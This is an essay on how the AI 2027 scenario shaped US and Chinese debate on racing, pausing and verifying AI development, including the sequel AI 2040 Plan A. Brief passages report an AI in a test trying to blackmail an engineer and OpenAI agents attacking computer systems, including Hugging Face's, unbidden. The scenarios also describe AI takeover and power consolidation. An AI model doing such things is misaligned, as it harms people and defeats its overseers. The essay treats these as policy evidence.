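The missile-gap forecasts gave dates and came from people with access to secrets, though they had no characters or plot. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet long-range missiles could put America in grave danger by about 1959. Its secret report soon leaked. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Joseph Alsop, a well-connected newspaper columnist, published a year-by-year forecast in which the Soviets led by 500 missiles to 30 in 1960 and by 2,000 to 130 in 1963.

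The agencies' estimates described what the Soviet Union could build if it made a great effort. In the public debate, people came to treat them as predictions of what it would build. Aschenbrenner's advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort could lead readers to make the same mistake. Planning for such an effort may be prudent, but the plan isn't evidence that China is making one.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the forecasts more believable by falsely boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but the flights were secret and had covered only part of the Soviet Union. American satellites began photographing the rest in August 1960. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

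The correction came too late to stop the build-up. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points. With a margin that small, the issue could have decided the election, but nobody can show that it did. In early 1961 he sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that the Soviets weren't ahead. The programmes continued after the new estimate, and America ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false forecast wasn't the only cause, because Eisenhower had started both programmes and the armed services wanted them anyway, but it made the number of missiles much harder to argue against.

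The gap also affected the Soviet Union. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly announced how far ahead America was. A year later Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba, partly to offset his weakness in long-range ones, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook America in intercontinental missiles. This looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy, though Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want more missiles and might have built them anyway.

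Of the three cases, the missile gap is the most worrying for *AI 2027*. The experts sincerely believed their forecasts, many readers mistook a possible future for a probable one, and the remedy was something America could do by itself. A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct. Satellites could count missile sites, and they can find large datacentres, but they can't show whether the people running the datacentres want superintelligence. Unlike the missile-gap forecasts, *AI 2027* gives the leading country a reason to fear its own weapon.

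### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence slowly die of radiation sickness. The war starts with a crisis over Berlin. Viewers never learn for certain which country launched its missiles first, and neither wins. The closing text expresses the hope that the film will inspire people and their leaders to find a way to avert such a day, but doesn't suggest one.

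Studies of the film's audience found less dramatic effects than its reputation suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing research by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, count it among the films that made an issue more important to the public and mobilized people. A team led by William Adams at George Washington University polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their opinions on nuclear policy. Both findings can be true, since a film can get people talking without changing what they want. Many viewers already feared nuclear war. The network also interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz straight after the film, which gave the government a chance to defend deterrence.

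President Reagan saw the film before the public did. On 10 October he wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In the same entry, in a part that accounts of the film's influence often omit, he concluded that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. The film led him to want both strong nuclear forces and no nuclear war, which he did not see as contradictory.

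His policy didn't change at once. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, which began to arrive the next day. In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The film may have contributed. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Moscow, and the treaty depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. In his memoirs Reagan compared the film to a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war that autumn, which suggests that it helped him picture what his generals were also telling him. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has denied a well-known story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the arms agreement.

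The race ending of *AI 2027* is more like *The Day After* than an invasion novel, because people die on both sides and neither country's weapons save it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the film had an advantage because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Nobody has seen a misaligned AI destroy a city. Anti-nuclear campaigners also had a simple proposal ready for frightened viewers, a freeze on nuclear weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union, which voters in several states had already backed in 1982. *AI 2027* came out with no comparable proposal, and America wins in its second ending, which never happens in the film.

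## What did readers in Washington and China take from AI 2027?

In May 2025, seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. No other senior American official seems to have said so in public. Vance's reaction matters more than most because he is one of the few people who could help arrange or block a pause in AI development, although it amounts to a few sentences in one interview. But he and nearly everyone else in Washington had been talking about an AI race with China well before the scenario existed.

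### Washington before April 2025

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, traces how American companies and politicians used competition with China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned senators that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, and told them that a pause would only hand America's power to adversaries.

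By early 2025, both parties were using the same language about AI. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. A few days later, President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI and asked for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, Axios reported that members of the U.S.-China Commission were still pitching their proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project to lawmakers and officials. One of them thought the timing of the latest news about China's AI was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls. In March, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

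At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and told European governments not to work with those regimes.

Little changed after *AI 2027* appeared. In May Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he argued that America should beat China by out-innovating it, not by copying European rules. Later that month the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters said America would lose the race without it. There is little reason to blame the scenario for all this, because Biden, OpenAI and Vance had said the same things as Cruz before it was published.

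A fairer test is whether readers of AI 2027 went on to talk about losing control of AI or stopping its development, ideas that few politicians had mentioned before April 2025. Most had spoken of AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, something like drones, that would serve whichever country built the best version.

### "I don't know"

Vance discussed AI with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, an interview he gave while in Rome for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV. He told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the guest or the paper, but Kokotajlo had just been on Douthat's podcast, so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

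Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who follow AI safety disagree about what this answer shows. One critic takes it as proof that the scenario failed completely, arguing that only readers who already care about AI safety will notice that the story is about safety, and everyone else will remember a thriller about beating China. The critic also argues that a politician who has to choose between a pause and beating China will always choose to beat China.

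A defender replies that the critic has forgotten that American officials have spent more than a decade asking how to stay ahead of China in every new technology. Given that history, it is a big change for a vice president to hear the word "pause" and not dismiss it, and it was reasonable of him to ask whether anyone could tell if China had stopped.

The defender is right about the starting point but gives Vance a little too much credit. Douthat raised both the pause and the arms race in his question. Vance added his own uncertainty and what he thought would happen if China kept going.

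His uncertainty is weak evidence for reading AI 2027 as a warning against racing. Three months earlier, in Paris, he had treated regulation mainly as a threat to the industry, but in Rome he left open the possibility of stopping work on AI altogether. However, politicians often say "I don't know" to hypothetical questions, and he might have said it without reading anything.

Vance's description of China is harder to reconcile with *AI 2027*. He feared that China would use AI to rule Americans, which is the danger Aschenbrenner described in *Situational Awareness*. In *AI 2027*, even the Chinese superintelligence doesn't serve Beijing. A reader who understood the main point of *AI 2027* would expect a hasty Chinese project to endanger China too, which would give Beijing its own reason to stop. It would be unfair to read too much into one spoken sentence, though, especially since "mediated"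 is vague.

Vance resembles the official in the earlier worked example who fears both losing control and a rival's permanent victory, and who therefore needs as much trust in the rival after reading the story as before. A way of checking on China might have moved Vance, since he asked about that. *AI 2027* has a good answer to his question, but it's in an appendix.

He may also have noticed that the story is kind to vice presidents, since one wins the 2028 election in the slowdown ending.

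### What Vance has said since

Vance's opinions on AI had become a news topic by 2026. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) was partly about jobs. In it, Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford's law school, said that no country seemed to have a proper plan for what AI would do to workers. Vance still didn't seem enthusiastic about AI in early September, when he told a podcast that he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around it (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*).

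Vance faced a real version of Douthat's question on 12 September, when Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and the heads of two rival companies agreed. Vance said he found it odd that the companies were asking the government to regulate them. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he compared their request to a "Trojan horse" and told Americans that they "should not be scared". He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that would deal with the risks and keep America ahead of China, according to *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (IANS, 2026). By October he was comparing the alarm about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the official response to COVID-19, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

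In Rome, Vance had connected two ideas, that a pause might be necessary and that China might not join in. By the autumn of 2026 he still insisted on staying ahead of China but publicly opposed slowing down. This is evidence against AI 2027 having a lasting effect as a warning, at least on what he says in public. He may think differently in private, since President Trump had already dismissed the companies' appeal by then and a vice president can't easily contradict him.

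Vance's suspicion of the companies isn't foolish, and people who disagree with him about nearly everything share it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public, and asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself.

### Congress gets frightened, twice

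In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing entitled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, in which humans fight machines that have escaped their control. Within about three sentences he had turned to China, which he said was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He presented the film's machines, which obey nobody, as a reason to fear AI that serves China. Vance had made a similar shift between the two dangers a month earlier.

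Beall (2025), one of the witnesses, told the committee that America was in two separate races with China. The first was for economic, military and political advantage, which members already understood. The second was to superintelligence, and he thought it got less attention because nothing like it had happened before.

Some members followed him. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, who asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI, and whether any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Of the remarks reported from the hearing, hers come closest to the lesson of *AI 2027*. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, welcomed the hearing as progress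 but thought members were still far too obsessed with beating China.

The hearing came less than three months after *AI 2027*, but the members had other sources. Krishnamoorthi used a film from 1999, and Tokuda was responding to Beall. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an Anthropic paper in which the company's AI had tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. Beall said he was grateful for the headlines about America's race with China because they had at least partly woken people up. He was using race talk to get politicians to listen to a warning, which suggests that race talk and warnings can sometimes reinforce each other.

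The second scare came in September 2026, when insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". One of the insiders, Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, told the BBC that people inside AI companies were genuinely afraid of what would happen to humanity in the next two years.

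Within a week, though, politicians were talking about China again. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America couldn't have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI labs responsible for what they made but also thought staying ahead was important. Qi (2026) reports both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In a press article, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts about winning.

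Coxon and his colleagues warned about extinction, but politicians still responded by talking about China. They might have responded the same way to a scenario that never mentioned DeepCent, the fictional Chinese AI company in *AI 2027*. This makes it harder to blame *AI 2027* for making the race seem inevitable.

Some members of Congress have gone further than the Speaker. Transformer reported in December 2026 on a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The bill has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Kokotajlo also testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as he describes in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

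### What changed the minds of the lab leaders

Amodei has believed for years that America must not fall behind China in AI, but his view on slowing down has changed a good deal. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought it impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI more capable.

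His plan has three steps:

- **Evaluators inside the companies:** outside experts, such as those from METR, get the kind of access that employees have and report on whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies:** AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise forbid it.
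- **Coordination with authoritarian governments:** America and its allies try to reach an understanding with countries such as China, as far as they can check that it is being kept.

However, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) highlights in *The Race to What?*. Amodei used to cite China as a reason not to slow down, and now uses it to decide how much to slow down. Aschenbrenner proposed much the same thing in 2024, when he wrote of giving up part of a lead for safety.

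The rule gives Amodei less time than he wants, since he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is about six months, as Kahl estimated in late 2025, using all of it would provide only half a year. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from holding China back, and he wants to try both. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for coordination with China on safety while America keeps its export controls. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants a law with speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI research entirely.

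Amodei's view of Chinese AI also resembles the slowdown ending, in which only the American company makes its AI safe. He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". Yet one of the two events he gives as reasons for slowing down is an American failure, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. He admits that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic. Bauschard accuses him of a deeper contradiction, worrying that AI will escape human control and then imagining it as an obedient Chinese weapon. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei allows for both possibilities, but he, Vance and Krishnamoorthi all move strikingly easily from one fear to the other.

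Events, rather than *AI 2027*, seem to have changed Amodei's mind. He writes that "two things" convinced him: the much faster progress since the summer of 2026, which he attributes to AI helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He doesn't list any scenario as a cause. Both developments resemble parts of *AI 2027*, so a defender could say that the story prepared people to recognize them. But Amodei had been working on the risks of AI since 2016 and didn't need Kokotajlo to explain them to him.

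Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, so they were responding to it and not to a scenario from the previous year. Altman described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). At the end of November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported.

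The heads of the leading companies are now asking for a slower pace, although the scenarios portray them as unable to stop, and the White House is the main obstacle. In *AI 2027* the President also chooses to race, but OpenBrain's leaders urge him to. The real administration isn't entirely consistent, though. Amodei notes that it has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its "Accord on Super Intelligence" favours putting evaluators inside the companies.

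### The story that reached China

*AI 2027* can encourage restraint on both sides only if its warning also reaches China, and the first Chinese versions did little to spread that warning.

Researchers who searched the main Chinese platforms found nine articles, posts, discussions and videos about AI 2027, most of them from 4 to 7 April 2025. Four of the nine left out the US–China race.

| Item | Known audience | What it did with the race |
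|---|---|---|
| Article on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Left it out |
| Discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 views | Discussed it, often angrily |
| Summary video on Bilibili, a video site | 105 views | Covered most of the early scenes but skipped the race ending |
| Excerpt from a podcast with Kokotajlo and Alexander on Bilibili | 844 views | Stopped before the part about China |
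| Post on Weibo, a social network | Unknown | Mentioned it briefly |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Unknown | Covered it in detail, but without the slowdown ending |
| Post on Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 views | Covered it faithfully and called it science fiction |
| Post on Tencent News | One like and one comment | Left it out, apart from a joke about China waking up |
| Post on the blog Yumiok | Unknown | Left it out |

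Of the articles that left out the race, the one on Sina Finance and The Paper probably reached the most people. Its timeline goes from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to Agent-5 consolidating its power in December 2027, without mentioning DeepCent, Chinese spies or Taiwan. Its readers learned that AI might take over the world but not that two countries were racing to build it, which is nearly the opposite of what Vance took away.

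They also missed the scenes in which China asks for a pause, because the edited timeline removes them along with the spies. Those scenes might have surprised readers in Beijing by showing that a group of Americans could imagine China as the side that wanted to stop.

Nobody knows who made the cuts, but most likely writers and editors removed whatever might get them into trouble. Readers in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, although it describes a coup against the Communist Party. Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilize large numbers of people, and hardly anybody was reading this. The site's availability is a weak hint that Beijing didn't regard AGI as a matter of national security, at least in April 2025. Heavy blocking would have been a much stronger hint that it did.

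Many Zhihu users who read about the race complained that AI 2027 treats China as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by his figure, 28 per cent of OpenAI consisted of Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that AI 2027 was meant to influence American policy, and a few said that Beijing should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. This fits the view that the scenario normalizes racing better than the view that it warns against it, since some readers wanted their own side to push harder. But we can learn very little about the Chinese government from a few angry comments, because it has its own analysts and doesn't depend on Zhihu.

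Abiri, who works in China, took the scenario as a warning. He cites it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to show that model theft can wipe out an advantage in safety, and that a faster race leaves diplomats less time for arms control. But he was writing in English and mostly about American policy.

So there is little reason to think *AI 2027* frightened China into racing or persuaded it to hold back. The scenario could still have influenced Beijing indirectly, through the policies and speeches of its readers in Washington.

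By 2026 anyone in China could read what American leaders were saying. On 16 September the Chinese news site ifeng reported Amodei's plan, Trump's refusal to slow down and Vance's Trojan horse remark in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). It quoted Trump as saying that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. The article did not leave out the rivalry, and the US president's statements are better evidence of American intentions than a think tank's story.

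The same day, *Global Times*, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, published Qi's article on the American debate. The Chinese experts in it saw no real difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't. They thought both camps meant to contain China and protect America's lead. That is unfair to Amodei, whose fears about AI are clearly sincere, but he wants to slow down only by as much as America leads, and to keep advanced chips out of China. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Beijing reacts with the same suspicion when American diplomats warn it about DeepCent-2.

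## What changed when the same team described a US–China deal instead?

In July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*, the same group, AI Futures Project, published the recommendations it had promised. *AI 2040: Plan A* is another year-by-year story, and it starts in much the same world, with companies racing towards superintelligence and on course to reach it in 2030. But in 2029 the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down together, which delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the text "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction".

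The authors recommend the deal but don't expect it to happen. They do predict what would follow if it did. Alexander wrote some of the text, though he isn't listed as an author this time. He explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the authors simply decided to make America wise in the story, while every other country has to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits from doing so.

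### What the two countries agree to

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize a podcast interview from late July in which Kokotajlo reduced the plan to four principles. The countries gain time by banning intelligence explosions, so AI still improves every year but at a more ordinary pace. Companies publish their AI research, but not their models' weights or their customers' conversations. Because the research is public and there is no intelligence explosion, dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, the two governments make the arrangement reversible in case it collapses.

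The third principle is the opposite of what happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' computing power. The authors now say they dislike that ending too. On the opening page of *AI 2040*, they write that *AI 2027* predicted either extinction or "irreversible concentration of power".

In the mid-2030s both countries stop at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep it in closely guarded datacentres and set it to work on alignment. Each country regulates its own companies and checks that the other is doing the same. Around 2040, when people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

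The authors expect even this slowdown to feel extremely fast. In their story, the economy grows so quickly that governments have to limit it to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives well on a dividend from the proceeds. Unlike some parts of the story, these figures are meant as predictions, and an official who finds them absurd may reject the treaty too.

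### How each side checks the other

The scheme is supposed to work even if each government expects the other to cheat as much as it can. It has three steps:

- **New chips:** only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in America, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. Inspectors from both countries make sure that new chips go only to licensed buyers.
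- **Existing chips:** most are in datacentres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of them.
- **Licensed sites:** the chips move to datacentres where monitoring equipment shows what they are doing, and the other country's auditors make sure that nobody has tampered with it.

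Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new datacentre. That is cheap compared with what companies are spending on AI, but the equipment isn't ready, and Alexander thought in July that it would take one or two years. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote on 1 December in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacentres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the datacentres could be switched back on.

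Outside research supports the idea for large datacentres, with some limits. States could combine several largely independent methods, such as security features built into the chips and separate devices attached to them, so that a state trying to cheat would have to defeat more than one. But Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Two countries could therefore have a working agreement on training AI and still be in an arms race over drones.

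The remaining 1.5 per cent of chips is the plan's most obvious weakness. The authors assume that China hides them and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this effort would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Publishing all research would give China everyone else's algorithms, but it would have very few chips to run them on. On these numbers, a deal would still be useful despite the hidden chips, but only for a limited time.

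Inspections also change the incentives in the earlier assurance game, where a country had to be more than two-thirds confident of its rival's restraint before holding back. Suppose inspectors catch cheating early, so a country that races alone gets 2 points instead of 3 and the one that held back gets 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint still gives each country 4 points, and racing together gives each 2. If *p* is again the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is always worth 2, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one-third. The scores are invented, but they show how a treaty can work without either country becoming more trusting or more afraid.

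### What happens if the deal breaks down

A long pause could make a later race worse. The two countries keep building datacentres during the 2030s, so if the deal collapsed they would resume racing with far more chips than they had in 2029. Kokotajlo thinks the increase could be tenfold or even a hundredfold. If the number of chips doubled every 18 months, it would be about a hundred times as large after ten years. An intelligence explosion that might have taken a year in 2029 could then take much less time.

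The team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If the agreement fails, the datacentres built under it are destroyed. Both countries then return to roughly the computing power they had at the start, so neither can gain an advantage by using the years of the agreement to prepare for a race.

It wouldn't put everything back as it was, because nobody can destroy ten years of published research. The threat may also be hard to believe by the mid-2030s, when most people's incomes depend on AI. A president who suspected a small violation would have to wreck much of the world's economy to punish it. Nuclear deterrence has the same problem but has lasted a long time, despite some frightening false alarms.

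The team doesn't expect the agreement to last forever. Alexander mentions the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide in a university. For these reasons, the team wants the agreement's work finished in about ten years.

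### Plans B, C, D and S

AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other ways America could respond to superintelligence. The group explained in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the letters began as private shorthand. Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, had already defined Plans A to D in 2025, mostly by how much governments and companies were prepared to do. Plan S goes further than any of those four.

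| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | Governments shut down the development of more advanced AI, perhaps by dismantling the chip industry | As long as the ban holds |
| **A** | America and China slow down together and check on each other | About a decade |
| **B** | There is no deal, but the US government helps American companies get further ahead and they spend the lead on safety | One to three years |
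| **C** | The most careful companies spend their own lead on safety | Some months |
| **D** | The leading companies go on racing and don't spend their lead | Very little |

By these definitions, Aschenbrenner's government project is a version of Plan B, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* falls between Plans B and C, and its race ending is Plan D.

In *Against SURA*, an essay from the end of October, Alexander (2026) describes how Plan C would work. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together, and the pause would last as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They would start it at the last possible moment, because AI on the brink of superintelligence would be the most useful for alignment research. He calls this dangerous, but he can't think of anything much better if nobody manages a global pause in time.

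The authors consider their own plan unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that reread the text and its supplements in October, reports 3 to 15 per cent, with Plan D the most likely at 25 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate at least once by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast.

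### From forecast to advocacy

*AI 2027* denied hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy, but *AI 2040* tries to bring about the future it describes. It aims to advocate "something that is actually good" and says, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen." AI Futures Project's launch post calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he answers "Not with that attitude" to a criticism in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

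This comes close to conceding that scenarios shape what readers think is possible. The authors claim only that advocacy can work, but they chose to advocate through a story, and Alexander draws on the economist Milton Friedman to explain why that might succeed. Friedman's theory is that political change happens in a crisis, and that the people who get their way are those with a plausible plan ready. If officials can remember a story about inspectors until a crisis comes, they can also remember a race scenario about a stolen model and a two-month lead.

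The authors don't draw that conclusion, and they have not said that *AI 2027* made a race more likely. They could fairly reply that people need an honest forecast as well as a good plan. They also used a story again because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed, and they wanted to test their own that way. The day after the launch, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, invited supporters of other proposals to write rival scenarios, and pointed out that nobody had yet worked any of them out in as much detail.

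*AI 2040* answers the criticism that the team offered no way out, but it came late, and many people who read *AI 2027* in 2025 won't have read the sequel. Its proposal, Plan A, is also less reassuring than remedies usually are. Health researchers find that frightening messages work better when people believe the recommended action will succeed, and the team thinks its plan probably won't be tried. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that "is probably not going to listen".

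The plan does give some readers something to do. Engineers can build monitoring devices, and officials can work on chip tracking and whistleblower protection. The great advantage of policies that help America race had been that they didn't need China's permission, and this work doesn't need it either.

### Slowing down at home first

In *AI 2040*, America and China make their deal before America seriously regulates its own companies. Within a month, the team was recommending the reverse order. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The team replied on 5 August with AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which contains four ways to slow American companies without waiting for Beijing:

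- **A temporary pause:** companies use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve their best models.
- **Minimum shares:** a company might have to spend 70 per cent of its computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for making AI more capable.
- **Older models for research:** companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
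- **A limit on risk:** outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the danger, and the government sets a ceiling.

The government could begin with the pause, then choose either the minimum shares or the older models, and work towards the limit on risk. The team prefers the risk limit but admits that it would be hard to do well. In its illustration, racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit could reduce that to about 40 per cent while America stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could add roughly 1 per cent of existential risk a month. The team contrasts this with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

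The team thinks America could slow down without China taking the lead. It estimates that America is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. If China got too close, America could speed up again. American companies are also bad at keeping secrets from foreign governments, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might get it almost at once. Slowing down while improving security could leave America with a larger lead.

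This is a good case for a pause of several months. It depends on Washington noticing in time that China is catching up, and on companies being able to restart quickly. The authors accept that America can gain at most a year or so this way, whereas an international agreement could last for years, possibly decades. Plan A mostly removes the objection about the lead because both countries slow down, but America deliberately gives up its lead.

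Kokotajlo took the domestic proposals to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The hearing was about AI agents that attack computer systems, and senators were paying close attention to OpenBrain's real counterparts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In his opening statement, Kokotajlo recommended much more openness about what AI companies are doing and a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested that cutting this to 10 per cent, for example, would slow them considerably.

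He didn't mention China in that statement. The race he described was between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The senators raised it instead. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," and Gary Peters, a Democrat, described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reports that Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government which restricts the internet so severely would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its economy. He was talking about control of AI within China, which Beijing could impose while still racing to build it. But wanting that control does give China its own reason to want limits.

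In the July interview, Kokotajlo had said that America should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese progress largely follows American progress, he expects a US slowdown to slow China too.

Two of his co-authors, Dean and Larsen, have since worked on how to enforce such rules. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they propose that companies log what all their chips are doing and publish the totals. They admit that simple records wouldn't be reliable enough once a slowdown gave companies a strong reason to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with further checks.

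### Would either government agree?

Critics of the plan often doubt America's part in it more than China's. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called it "a work of fantasy" because it assumes that America makes only good decisions, and asked which politician could put the deal together. The commenter argued that only a president with Richard Nixon's anti-communist record could have opened relations with China.

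The authors assumed that the US would act wisely, so their story is hardly evidence that it would. They put more effort into explaining why China would agree. China also worries about losing control and about social disruption, and because it is behind, a treaty that enforced a tie would improve its position. This matches *AI 2027*, where China usually asks for a deal and the US usually turns it down. The two scenarios differ largely because the US has a different president in each.

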